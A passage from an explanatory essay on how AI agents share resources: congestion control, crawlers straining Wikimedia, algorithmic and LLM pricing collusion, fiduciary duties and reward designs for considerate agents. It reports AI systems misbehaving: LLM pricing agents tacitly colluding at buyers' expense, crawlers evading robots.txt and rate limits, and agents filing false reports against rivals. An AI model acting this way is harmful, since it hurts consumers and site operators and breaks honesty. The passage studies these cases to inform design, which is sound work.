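| 25 round trips later, link full | 53.75 | 46.25 | 7.5 |

Adding the same amount to both flows' rates doesn't change the gap between them, but halving both rates halves the gap, since A/2 − B/2 = (A − B)/2. The flows therefore approach equal shares without any information about each other's rate or existence. Doubling to speed up and subtracting a fixed amount to slow down would instead widen the gap.

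The example assumes that both flows have the same round-trip time. In reality, delays can differ, and Illick, Roger and colleagues emphasise in *Making Congestion Control Algorithms Insensitive to Underlying Propagation Delays* that these differences strongly affect how flows divide a link. If flow A's round trip took half as long as B's, A would add 1 Mbps twice as often and settle at twice B's rate.

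The rule also divides the link among flows, and a person can open as many flows as they like. A program with ten connections gets roughly ten shares, and so does an AI agent that starts ten helpers with one connection each, even if every connection follows the rule.

### A newcomer that ignored lost packets

Two widely used algorithms, Reno and Cubic, speed up until the queue overflows and packets are lost, then slow down. Filling the queue causes long delays. Google introduced BBR in 2016 to address this. BBR estimates the link's speed and shortest round-trip time, and sends at a matching pace. Its first version largely ignored lost packets.

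In the two-flow example, suppose flow A stays at 80 Mbps even when packets are lost. Flow B reaches 20 Mbps, loses a packet and drops to 10. Ten round trips later it is back at 20 and must halve its rate again. B averages 15 Mbps indefinitely, and its backing off never brings the two rates closer together.

*Beyond Jain's Fairness Index* (Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues, 2019) reports that a BBR flow competing with one Reno flow takes about 40% of the link, which is less than an equal share. But it also takes about 40% when competing with thousands of flows, which have to divide the rest. On links with short queues, the first version of BBR could leave Cubic flows with almost no capacity.

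Major content providers had deployed BBR widely by the time researchers worked out these effects. Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* that Google then produced a second version and a third, which all its sites were using by 2025. They also report that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, will not standardise BBR until it coexists better with Cubic.

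### Measuring harm to the incumbents

The dispute over BBR raised the question of how much a newcomer may take. Researchers usually compared flows with equal shares, often using a score called Jain's fairness index. In 2019 Ware and colleagues proposed measuring *harm* instead:

harm = (x − y) / x

Here x is how well the incumbent does without the newcomer (its solo baseline), and y is how well it does with the newcomer present. For quantities where less is better, such as delay, the formula is (y − x) / y. Zero means no harm, and 1 is the maximum.

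In one example, Alice's video call runs at 15 Mbps with a delay of 40 milliseconds. When her roommate Charlie starts a large download, the call drops to 10 Mbps and the delay rises to 50 milliseconds. Charlie's download has caused a harm of 0.33 to the call's speed and 0.2 to its delay.

They propose that a new algorithm should harm flows that use an established one no more than those flows already harm each other. They prefer this test to equal shares for several reasons. Cubic flows don't share equally even with each other, so developers treat equality as an impossible ideal and ignore it. Equal shares also make little sense for delay, because everybody wants as little of it as possible. And if one flow gets 90 Mbps and the other gets 10, the fairness index is the same whichever flow is the newcomer, although users of the old algorithm have reason to complain only if theirs is the slow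 one.

The solo baseline also accounts for what the incumbent could have used. If a flow never takes more than 10% of a link, a newcomer that takes the other 90% does it no harm but would fail an equal-shares test.

Turning the principle into an exact limit is harder. One option lets a new flow do as much harm as the worst existing type of traffic, but then a single rare type that starves its neighbours would allow every new flow to do the same. A stricter option compares the new flow only with an old flow carrying the same traffic. Under this limit, if long downloads take 75% of a link and short ones 25% with the old algorithm, a better algorithm could never give short downloads more than 25%. Ware and colleagues prefer a symmetric limit, which is the larger of the harms that the two old flows do to each other. This would let short downloads take up to 75%, completely reversing the original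 shares.

The test favours incumbents, as its authors intended. It doesn't protect newcomers, and it lets a newcomer treat established flows as badly as they already treat each other. Its authors leave open how widely used an algorithm must be to deserve protection, whether to judge the average or the worst case, and who would enforce the limit.

Zapletal and Kuipers (2023) question the concern with rates more broadly in *Slowdown as a Metric for Congestion Control Fairness*, where they found that unequal rates did not cause slowdown and so were "not a problem per se". Still, *To Adopt or Not to Adopt L4S-Compatible Congestion Control?* (2024) used the harm approach to judge a newer family of algorithms without requiring a 50–50 split. The IETF's 2025 guidance is to consider whether a proposed algorithm could do more harm than those already standardised.

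In their 2026 study, Ware and colleagues identify a flaw in the original measure. When a third flow joins two others, equal sharing costs each of the two 33% of its speed. When a fourth joins three, it costs each 25%. The first harm is larger, though nobody has misbehaved. For long flows, they therefore subtract the harm that equal sharing would cause:

relative harm = harm − (1 − number of incumbents / total number of flows)

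A BBR flow that takes 40% from one Reno flow causes a harm of 0.4, but equal sharing would have caused 0.5, so its relative harm is −0.1. If it takes 40% from a thousand flows, its relative harm is almost 0.4. Subtracting the harm of equal sharing makes very different cases comparable, but it also makes equal shares the standard again for long flows.

By this measure, the third version of BBR is much better than the first. On a 25 Mbps link with five Cubic flows and one BBR flow, relative harm fell from 0.68 to 0.09. But there was little change on fast links with long delays. When four short BBR flows interrupted one long Cubic flow, the Cubic flow took about as long to recover as it had with the first version.

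A short test can also miss most of the harm that some flows do to another. In one three-minute experiment, a Cubic flow sharing a 200 Mbps link with two BBR flows averaged 22.68 Mbps, but it got only 4.16 Mbps once the flows had settled. An equal share would have been about 67 Mbps.

### Congestion control learned by machine

Developers can also train a congestion control algorithm with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for high speed and low delay. The algorithm won't learn to back off unless its reward or training favors doing so.

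*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Application-Specific TCP Congestion-Control* (2025) reports nearly perfect equality among applications on three network layouts and for three objectives. But all the applications in each test used the paper's learned algorithm with the same objective, so the result doesn't show how the algorithm affects anyone else's traffic.

*Fair-Aurora* (2026) tests this by pairing a learned algorithm, Aurora, with one Cubic flow over 50 runs. The original Aurora got 9.5 times as much throughput (data delivered per second) as Cubic. The modified version that was fairest to Cubic reduced this ratio to 5.2. It responded more strongly to lost packets, which made it behave more like Cubic. Sharing with this version cut Cubic's throughput by an average of 12% compared with running alone, and sharing with another modified version cut it by 33%.

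A ratio of 5.2 and a loss of only 12% can both be true if Cubic used less than a fifth of the link when it had the link to itself. Aurora would then have mostly taken capacity that Cubic left idle, which is the case the solo baseline is meant to account for. But the low harm score would also partly reflect Cubic's weakness on those links. On a link that Cubic could fill alone, a ratio of 5.2 would mean a harm of at least 0.84.

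The experiment supports training for restraint, since changing how the algorithm responds to lost packets helped considerably. It also suggests that an algorithm sharing well with copies of itself is poor evidence that it will share well with different algorithms.

### How websites ask for restraint

Website owners have two main ways to ask automated visitors to hold back. The older one is *robots.txt*, a text file that they publish at a standard address. A *crawler*, a program that fetches pages in bulk, is supposed to read the file first, find the instructions for its own name or for all crawlers, and follow them. Owners can use the file to ask for a delay between requests or to put some or all pages off limits, but the file can't block anything by itself.

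A website can set a rate limit, which responds to actual use. The server counts each client's requests and, above a limit, returns an error code meaning "too many requests", sometimes with a time to wait. A well-designed client waits and doubles its delay if the server refuses again, much like a Wi-Fi radio. The limit depends on the server recognising the client, so an operator who spreads requests over thousands of network addresses can stay below it at each one.

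*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) measured how well crawlers comply with robots.txt instructions of increasing strictness, from a delay between requests to a ban on fetching anything except robots.txt itself. Compliance fell as the instructions became stricter. Crawlers for search engine optimisation complied most, followed closely by AI assistants and AI search crawlers. The researchers were surprised that the two AI groups ranked so high, because complaints about AI companies are widespread.

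Other findings vary. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study in which AI crawlers showed only moderate compliance, partly because some bots used false names, and another in which the major crawlers generally complied. Such studies depend heavily on crawlers identifying themselves, so violations by a crawler that poses as an ordinary web browser are not counted against its operator.

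Site owners have responded with more restrictions on AI crawlers, which rose rapidly in 2023 and 2024 according to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare has since introduced an extra line for robots.txt that lets owners state separate preferences for search, AI training and use in AI answers. These preferences are no more binding on crawlers than the rest of robots.txt.

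### The load on Wikimedia

The best-documented case is the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) report that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of automated programs collecting material for AI models.

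Bots made about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic, so a bot's page view generates on average about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a person's. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres close to readers, but serves rarely read pages from its core data centres, which is more expensive. Crawlers request more of these rarely read pages because they go through everything, while people tend to read the same popular pages.

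The extra load also leaves less room for surges. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a long video of a 1980 presidential debate. Their viewing doubled network traffic, and pages loaded slowly for some readers for about an hour. Crawlers had already used up capacity that Wikimedia would otherwise have had in reserve.

Smaller sites have similar complaints. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports that Drew DeVault, who founded the software platform SourceHut, titled a post "Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face". In a survey of museums, libraries and archives by the Engelberg Center at New York University, 39 of 43 respondents had seen traffic rise, and 27 of them blamed bots collecting AI training data. The centre warns that institutions with bot problems were more likely to respond.

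In May 2026 Wikidata's query service, which lets people search Wikimedia's database of facts, was partly down for almost four days. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) summarises Wikimedia's account. At the peak, half of all outside requests timed out. The overloaded database also sent "too many requests" replies to Wikimedia's own updating software, so six servers kept returning data more than 20 hours old.

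Engineers set their first limits using a sample of one request in 128, which missed a scraper (a program that extracts data in bulk). If a client sends 100 very resource-intensive queries, such a sample has about a 46% chance of missing all of them. The limits also blocked legitimate users. On the fourth day, somebody found the scraper by reading the logs by hand.

In October Wikimedia linked the outage to OpenAI's agents, which had visited millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity. The link is uncertain because Wikimedia has not established that these agents were the scraper its sample missed, and because the service already ran on fragile, outdated software.

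### Wikimedia's response

In April 2025 Wikimedia updated its policy for bots, asking them to use bulk copies of its data where possible and to download media files over at most two connections at a combined 25 Mbps. A Wikipedia editor called HaeB, commenting below the reprinted article by Mueller and colleagues, objected that the considerate option of using a bulk copy did not exist for media files, because Wikimedia had not offered a public one for over a decade.

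A crawler that obeys the limit has little hope of copying the collection. If the 144 million files averaged 4 megabytes each, downloading them at 25 Mbps would take almost six years. Mueller replied that bots also scraped material available in bulk, because their operators wanted one tool that worked on every website. The lack of a bulk alternative for images makes it harder to condemn a crawler that takes too many of them, but it doesn't excuse one that scrapes text Wikimedia already offers in bulk.

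Wikimedia then moved towards enforcement. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) sets out a plan for March and April 2026 to place low limits on unidentified clients, which made about a third of the requests to Wikimedia's programming interfaces. Clients that identified themselves would get higher limits, and community-approved bots would be exempt.

Volunteers worried about the paperwork, and one contributor to Wikitech-l (2026), a developers' mailing list, feared that people facing a month-long discussion before a simple analysis might not bother. The reply was that the exemptions and the limits for identified users should be enough for most bots. The objection is still serious, because registration burdens small operators who follow the rules, while an operator willing to fake an identity can avoid it.

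### Why the custom held better on links

A sender that overloads a link usually loses some of its own packets and has to send them again. A crawler that overloads a website may lose little, because it can fetch pages from other sites in the meantime. But self-interest can't fully explain why senders hold back on links, since BBR, a congestion-control algorithm, did well while ignoring lost packets.

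Most programmers never have to decide whether to hold back on network links, because they use the congestion control built into the operating system. A few developers therefore decide for nearly everyone. Anyone who writes a web crawler, by contrast, has to decide whether it reads robots.txt and what it does after a refusal. Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, say that large companies don't always know how much traffic they generate, and that several teams in one company may collect the same data. An AI developer could similarly build back-off into the software through which all its agents reach the web, with one shared limit per site.

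The two customs also differ in how much they require users to give up. Halving a flow's rate delays a download but seldom prevents it, and the flow can speed up again within moments. Obeying a ban in robots.txt means giving up the material for good, even if the server is idle. The lower compliance with stricter instructions fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The pattern also suggests that a site owner worried mainly about load should ask crawlers to slow down before banning them, and should offer a bulk copy.

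A network link can slow traffic without identifying the senders, because any flow that responds to lost packets slows down when it loses them. Websites have to identify clients to limit them, and Petrillo and Müller point out that anyone can pretend to be a particular company's bot. Some crawlers ignore robots.txt and get around rate limits. Blocks strict enough to stop them also shut out harmless users, such as one in January 2026 whose program made two requests an hour.

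Websites once gained readers from search engines in return for tolerating their crawlers. Wikimedia depends on these visits to find new volunteers and donors. When a model answers from a page without naming it, the site has little reason to tolerate the load from crawlers, so owners tighten their rules and crawlers have more to gain by evading those rules.

The difference in restraint between network links and websites is one of degree. Many of the best-known AI crawlers appear to follow robots.txt, and BBR spread across the internet before anyone had shown that it was safe for other traffic on the same links. But researchers could run BBR's public code in a laboratory, measure the harm and press Google to reduce it, whereas Wikimedia's engineers needed four days to find one scraper in their own logs.

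## Deciding whose interests count in markets

When a sender slows down on a busy network link, the other users gain the capacity it gives up. In a market, holding back can hurt people who have no say in the decision. If a shop decides not to undercut the shop across the road, its competitor benefits but customers pay more. Before training an agent to consider others, a designer therefore has to decide who those others are. This depends on what the agent shares with them, which in a market may be an exchange's computers, the orders waiting there, or customers.

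### Message capacity and market depth

An exchange's computers process every order, change and cancellation that traders send. A burst of messages from one trader can delay everyone else's, so exchanges ration this capacity by rule. They limit how many messages a trader may send per second. Many also cap the *order-to-trade ratio*, as European Union rules have required since 2018. In simplified form, the ratio is

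(order messages sent / trades made) − 1

A trader whose 1,000 messages lead to 10 trades has a ratio of 99. If the exchange's cap is 50, the trader has to send fewer messages or trade more often.

These limits make an agent show regard for other traders without having to know who they are. But a trader can lower its ratio by making tiny, pointless trades. The limits are also hard to meet for market makers, firms that constantly offer both to buy and to sell, because they have to update their offers whenever prices move. Other traders depend on those offers, so exchanges often allow market makers a higher ratio.

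The *depth* of a market is the quantity of orders waiting at each price. Suppose sellers offer 100 shares at €10.00, 100 at €10.10 and 100 at €10.20. If an agent buys the cheapest 200, the next buyer of 100 shares pays €20 more than before. That €20 is a transfer to a seller who wanted to trade, not an external cost. Leaving the cheapest offers for other buyers would not help the sellers who posted them, because they want somebody to accept. The agent does owe other traders honest orders. If it posts large orders that it intends to cancel, they will misjudge how much they can trade. American and European law ban this practice, known as spoofing.

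### Why sparing a rival hurts buyers

Customers are also limited in number, and a seller that wins one usually takes that customer from somebody else. The market that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated shows why this loss differs from a slower job on a shared machine. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. The share of customers who buy from seller A is

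e^((2 − a)/0.25) / [e^((2 − a)/0.25) + e^((2 − b)/0.25) + 1]

where a and b are the two prices and the final 1 represents the option of buying nothing. The Nash equilibrium price is about 1.47. The sellers' joint profit is highest at about 1.93, the price a monopolist owning both would choose. With 100 potential customers, the formula gives these results:

| | Both charge 1.93 | A cuts to 1.66 | Both charge 1.47 |
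|---|---|---|---|
| Seller A's profit | 33.7 | 41.2 | 22.3 |
| Seller B's profit | 33.7 | 20.0 | 22.3 |
| Buyers' benefit beyond what they pay | 32.7 | 45.8 | 71.5 |
| Total | 100 | 107 | 116 |

When A cuts its price, A gains about 7 and B loses about 14. An agent that weighed only the two sellers' interests would leave the price alone, just as an agent with due regard declines to run a third job on the three-agent machine. But buyers gain 13 from the cut, so the total for buyers and sellers rises. The sellers face a social dilemma, and buyers are better off if the sellers never resolve it.

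If the calculation also includes the buyers with equal weight, the total is highest when both sellers charge 1, the cost of production. A's owner then earns nothing, so no firm would use such an agent. A pricing agent can instead ignore its rival's profit and compete for its owner, which in this model leads to a price of 1.47. In experiments, however, agents that pursue only their own profits do not always settle at that price.

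### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Calvano and colleagues used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each seller's algorithm can choose among 15 prices and remembers only the last price that each seller charged, so it can face 225 situations. It keeps a table with an estimate of long-run profit for every price in every situation, 3,375 entries in all. After each round it updates one entry:

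new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ is the weight on future profit, 0.95 in the main experiment. The algorithm picks prices at random at first, then gradually shifts to the price with the highest estimate. The algorithms can't exchange messages, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

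In experiments by Calvano and colleagues, pricing algorithms earned 70–90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring over the Nash equilibrium across a wide range of settings. In a representative experiment of 1,000 sessions, the figure was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a round, the other cut too, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the cut lost money for the seller that made it. The researchers concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts, which economists consider the mark of genuine collusion.

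In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) reproduced the high prices in 1,024 pairs of algorithms but reject this explanation. Forcing one algorithm to raise its price also made its rival cut its price in 960 of the pairs. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best available change of strategy would have raised an algorithm's profit by 17.5% on average. The algorithms keep prices high because they never find that strategy, not because punishment makes it unprofitable. When the researchers paired algorithms that had learned separately and switched learning off, prices fell most of the way to the competitive level.

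In tests by Calvano and colleagues, algorithms with no memory, which can't punish anyone, priced almost competitively. This gives their account some support, but the newer study's evidence against deterrence is stronger because it examines every possible response to a rival's fixed strategy. Buyers pay the high price whichever account is right. The dispute matters more for remedies, since breaking up a pair of algorithms may help only until the new partners have learned to price together.

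The practical objection to these experiments is that the algorithms took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) also finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. The objection about slow learning is becoming weaker, because *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced learning algorithms reached collusive prices much faster in some runs.

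### Language models as sellers

Language models need no such training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. All the agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit. In 21 runs the prompt also included an instruction not to undermine profitability, and in another 21 it included a note that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

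Both prompts led to prices above the Nash level. The first led to higher prices than the second, with profits close to a monopoly's. Fish and colleagues then rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent set a higher price than it originally had, so concern about price wars at least partly caused the high prices. The main results also held for GPT-5.2.

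In later experiments, the outcome depended heavily on who was in the market. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Average prices exceeded the Nash level in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two patient agents priced 22% above the competitive level. The gap shrank to 10% when one of them considered only the short run, and to 7% when one had less data on its competitor. Three patient agents priced 36% above the competitive level, but five priced only 3% above it.

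In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four sellers used the cheapest models from four companies. Markets made up entirely of Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT markets captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. In mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest prices but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it. An agent that avoids undercutting competitors can therefore hurt both buyers and its own user.

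The way a firm sets up its agent can also affect prices, in ways that an inspector who reads only the prompt would miss. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could sustain high prices when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round. Prices moved towards competitive levels when agents instead saw summaries of their own profits and only occasionally updated a range of prices.

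These are simplified markets, but Lee also cites some field evidence. In a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

### Independent adaptation and agreement

Competition law forbids firms to agree on prices, but it generally lets each firm watch its competitors' prices and respond in its own interest, even if they all end up charging the same. As Calvano and colleagues point out, algorithms that arrive at high prices without communicating escape a law aimed at agreements.

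American appeals courts have so far considered a different arrangement, in which competitors use the same software. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a complaint against Las Vegas hotels. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to let a similar case proceed, this one against Atlantic City casino-hotels, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) explains that these hotels allegedly gave a shared platform current, non-public data on prices and occupancy, knew that their competitors did the same, and usually followed the platform's recommendations. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels* identifies the alleged pooling of confidential data as an important difference between the cases. The Third Circuit decided only that the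 plaintiffs may try to prove that the hotels conspired.

European law may reach further. The Culled Criterion's *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026) reports that guidelines the European Commission adopted in September allow shared pricing algorithms to support a finding of collective dominance, where several firms hold market power together.

This law is hard to apply to an agent trained to consider others. If one firm's agent independently avoids undercutting competitors, there is no agreement. But suppose a developer sells the same agent to every hotel in a city, and each hotel knows that the others' agents will also avoid undercutting. The hotels have not pooled data, but each relies on the others' restraint. A court could see this as parallel adaptation or as an agreement made through the developer, and the hotel rulings do not settle which it is.

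Explicit coordination is also riskier in markets than on a shared computer, where agents that exchange messages about who runs which job are avoiding waste. Sellers' agents that exchange messages about prices may be forming a cartel. Price coordination harms buyers whether or not a court would find it illegal, so a developer should exclude competitors' profits from the interests a pricing agent protects. The agent should still consider competitors when it uses something they share. For example, it shouldn't overload a rival's website by checking its prices every second.

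Excluding rivals' profits is not enough, since the agents in the experiments were never told to protect them. Garra also tested a warning in the prompt, which lowered prices but left some above the Nash level. Two other remedies worked better than the warning. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the Nash level, and adding another active seller lowered them further.

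### Users, outsiders, future users and other agents

The narrowest choice is to count only those who use the resource. They are relatively easy to identify, and a designer can measure their losses by comparing how each does with how it would do alone. But a group of users can serve its own interests at everyone else's expense, as a cartel does.

Users may also misrepresent their interests. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let agents report competitors for breaking rules, and any agent reported was removed immediately. Half the agents came from models trained on harmful advice or insecure code. In simulations of marketing and chatbot services, these agents filed many false reports, and well-behaved agents lost their places almost as fast as badly behaved ones. In a simulated fishery their reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing hurt the agents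 that reported it. A designer who learns about harm from users' complaints should therefore be more sceptical when the complainant gains from a competitor's removal.

Counting the interests of everyone affected would include buyers, who lose from high prices but don't set them. It would also cover harm not caused by a cartel. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of shopping agents, at consumers' expense. But almost any action affects somebody. A purchase changes what suppliers earn and what other buyers pay, and an agent cannot trace all of these effects. Space law limits the interests that count to "corresponding interests", and a designer could similarly count only substantial effects that the agent can foresee.

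Future users deserve weight when present use leaves them less. Overfishing leaves fewer fish to breed, but using idle computing time tonight takes nothing from tomorrow's users. A seller that charges less than its costs can also affect future users, because it may drive out competitors and then raise prices. But future users can't state what they need, and there may be so many of them that their interests would outweigh any present use. The Chagos tribunal's approach offers a limit, because Mauritius's future interest rested on a definite promise. A designer could count existing reservations and the lasting depletion of a stock, and ignore vague possibilities.

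Other AI agents usually act for people, so delaying an agent's work harms its user. An agent often can't tell whether a person or a program sent a request, which is a practical reason to treat them alike. But if every agent counts separately, an operator can gain a larger share by starting more agents, just as a user can gain more of a network link by opening more connections. It is better to count each person or organisation behind the agents once. In a market, regard for another seller's agent is regard for a competitor. A designer can divide a computing budget without deciding whether AI systems have interests of their own.

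For most shared resources, a reasonable default is to count the interests of current users, those with definite future claims, and outsiders who face substantial, foreseeable harm. In pricing, this default needs an exception excluding competitors' profits.

### Loyalty to the user

An agent also has duties to the person it works for. *The Fiduciary Frame* (Nair, 2026) describes two American proposals to make such duties law. Senator Mark Warner's discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, released on 29 June 2026, would require agents to follow users' instructions, act with ordinary prudence and avoid self-dealing, and users could not waive these duties. For example, an agent could not secretly favour a supplier that pays its developer. In August, Smith, Wu and King of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI proposed that developers and deployers owe users a duty of loyalty, which Nair takes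 to mean acting solely in the user's interest.

Read literally, a duty to act in the user's "sole interest" conflicts with due regard. On the three-agent machine, a third job harms the others more than it helps the user, but a duty to serve only the user requires the agent to run it. The ban on self-dealing does not create this conflict, because an agent that limits its jobs on a shared machine earns nothing for its developer.

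People who work for others already accept limits that protect outsiders. A ship's captain works for the owner but still has to give way to other ships, even if the detour makes the cargo late. An AI agent can likewise pursue its user's goals while due regard for others limits how it does so. The law would have to allow this, because without an exception for harm to others, a developer that trained agents to hold back for others' sake might be breaking its duty to the agents' users.

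Disclosure would remove part of the conflict. A developer could tell users in advance when the agent will hold back, and the agent could report each time it does, so that the user can ask the machine's operator for a larger share. But disclosure doesn't help if the user responds by ordering the agent to run everything. The agent then has to disobey its user or let the others bear the loss, and lawmakers would need to decide which it should do.

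A pricing agent that is loyal to its owner will undercut a competitor when that is profitable, which also helps buyers. But if all the sellers' agents have learned to keep prices high, each owner benefits from prices staying high. Loyalty then gives the agent no reason to lower its price, so buyers need protection from competition law or from a limit that the agent's owner can't remove.

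## Rewarding agents for the effects they have on others

Reinforcement learning gradually shifts an agent towards the actions that bring it the most reward. The total reward it collects from a given point onwards is its *return*. If the reward covers only its own user's results, the agent has no reason to limit its use of a shared machine, so researchers have tried several ways of including other people's results in the reward. The ships described earlier lost reward for breaking a collision rule. The methods below don't require anyone to write a rule first, because they base the reward on what happens to the others.

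The methods can lead to quite different behaviour. Suppose agents A and B share the machine from the first section, where each job is worth 12 points minus the total number of jobs running. B always runs two jobs, which are urgent and worth three times as much to its user. A chooses how many jobs to run.

| Jobs A runs | A's score | B's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 9 | 54 | 63 |
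| 2 | 16 | 48 | 64 |
| 3 | 21 | 42 | 63 |
| 4 | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| 5 | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 48 |

If A's reward is its own score, it runs five jobs. Each of them takes 6 points from B.

### Adding a weight for other people's results

The most direct method adds the others' results to the agent's reward. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed a reward that, leaving out a discount for delay, is

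reward = α₁ × own reward + α₂ × expected future return of the others

The agent receives the second term when it finishes its task and leaves the environment to whoever comes next. The weights α₁ and α₂, called caring coefficients, set how much the agent's own results and the others' results count. The others' return is an expectation because the agent may not know who they are or what they want. The designer has to list the possibilities and give each a probability.

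A variant for agents that act at the same time uses the others' current rewards instead. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested it in a small simulated workshop, where two agents each had to build a box and needed the same key to enter the factory. The second agent followed a fixed routine. Agents lost a point for every step, so all the scores are negative.

| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
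|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so it will return the key if it gives the other's points a weight just above 1/90 of its own. If it lets the other go first, it loses 8 points and the other gains 8, which is worthwhile only if it gives the other's points more weight than its own. Due regard would require the first agent to return the key but not to let the other go first.

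With a weight of 1, agent A maximises the total and runs two jobs. With a weight of one third, it runs four.

When an agent's actions affect several others, the designer also has to choose how to combine their interests. In another example, agents enter a room at different points to play with a doll, and the first agent has to decide where to leave it. If the first agent's reward uses the average of the others' returns, the agent leaves the doll close to most of them. If the reward uses the worst-off agent's return, the first agent leaves the doll where the longest walk is as short as possible. A third version penalises making anyone worse off than at the start but gives no credit for improvements, and the agent leaves the doll where it was. This version is closest to due regard, which does not oblige anyone to help. The worst-off version protects a small user whose interests could be outweighed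 in an average, but it lets one user with extreme needs determine what everyone else may do.

Each party can also have its own weight, so a pricing agent could give its competitors' profits a weight of zero. But high weights can have odd results. In one example, an agent that gave a neighbour's garden ten times the weight it gave itself gave up 50 points to build a fence that forced a third agent to take a longer route.

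Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they did not work out how to obtain realistic estimates of what others want. They also note that an agent may avoid ever finishing its task if finishing brings a penalty for its effects on others.

### Penalising side effects

An earlier method avoids guessing what others want by protecting the agent's own future options. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, add a bonus for remaining able to do other things later:

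bonus = β × sum over possible future tasks of (probability of the task × how quickly the agent could complete it from here)

An agent that breaks a vase while carrying a box loses part of the bonus, because it can no longer put flowers in the vase. The designer therefore doesn't have to list vases among the things to protect.

The simple version gives the agent a reason to interfere with people. If somebody is eating, future tasks involving the food will soon become impossible, so the agent can protect its bonus by taking the food away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent's options with what would have been possible under a default course of action, such as doing nothing, so that the agent gets no credit for preserving an option that would have disappeared anyway. They proved that this removes the incentive to interfere in environments without randomness.

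The comparison has to start from the beginning of the task. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the default is recalculated at every step, a broken vase becomes the default outcome once the door is open, and the agent has no reason to close it.

The do-nothing default resembles the solo baseline, but the penalty depends on what the agent itself could do later. A's jobs finish by morning and leave the machine as it was, so A would lose little or no bonus by running five of them, however much they slowed B down. The method is better suited to preventing lasting damage, such as a deleted file, than to preventing congestion.

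### Judging others by one's own experience

An agent can also estimate another's interests by imagining itself in the same position. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), an agent learns how good different situations are for itself, then evaluates an imagined situation in which it and the other have swapped places:

value = β × value of its own situation + (1 − β) × value of the swapped situation

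Here β measures selfishness, and an agent with β = 1 ignores the other. Bussmann and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that shared a room with a cat. Either could harm the other in a collision, and a harmed cat left the room, which removed the robot's only source of danger. More selfish robots survived longer and harmed more cats. Less selfish robots eventually learned to survive without harming the cat, but took longer to do so. In a second test, a robot and a person collected batteries, each worth less than the one before. They shared the batteries most equally when β was 0.5. At 0.25, the robot left itself with fewer batteries than the person.

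The method fails where the two parties value different things. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, which would not be good for a cat. On the shared machine, A would assume that B's jobs are worth the same as its own. With equal weights, A would run four jobs, leaving B with 36 points instead of the 48 B would have if A knew that B's jobs were urgent.

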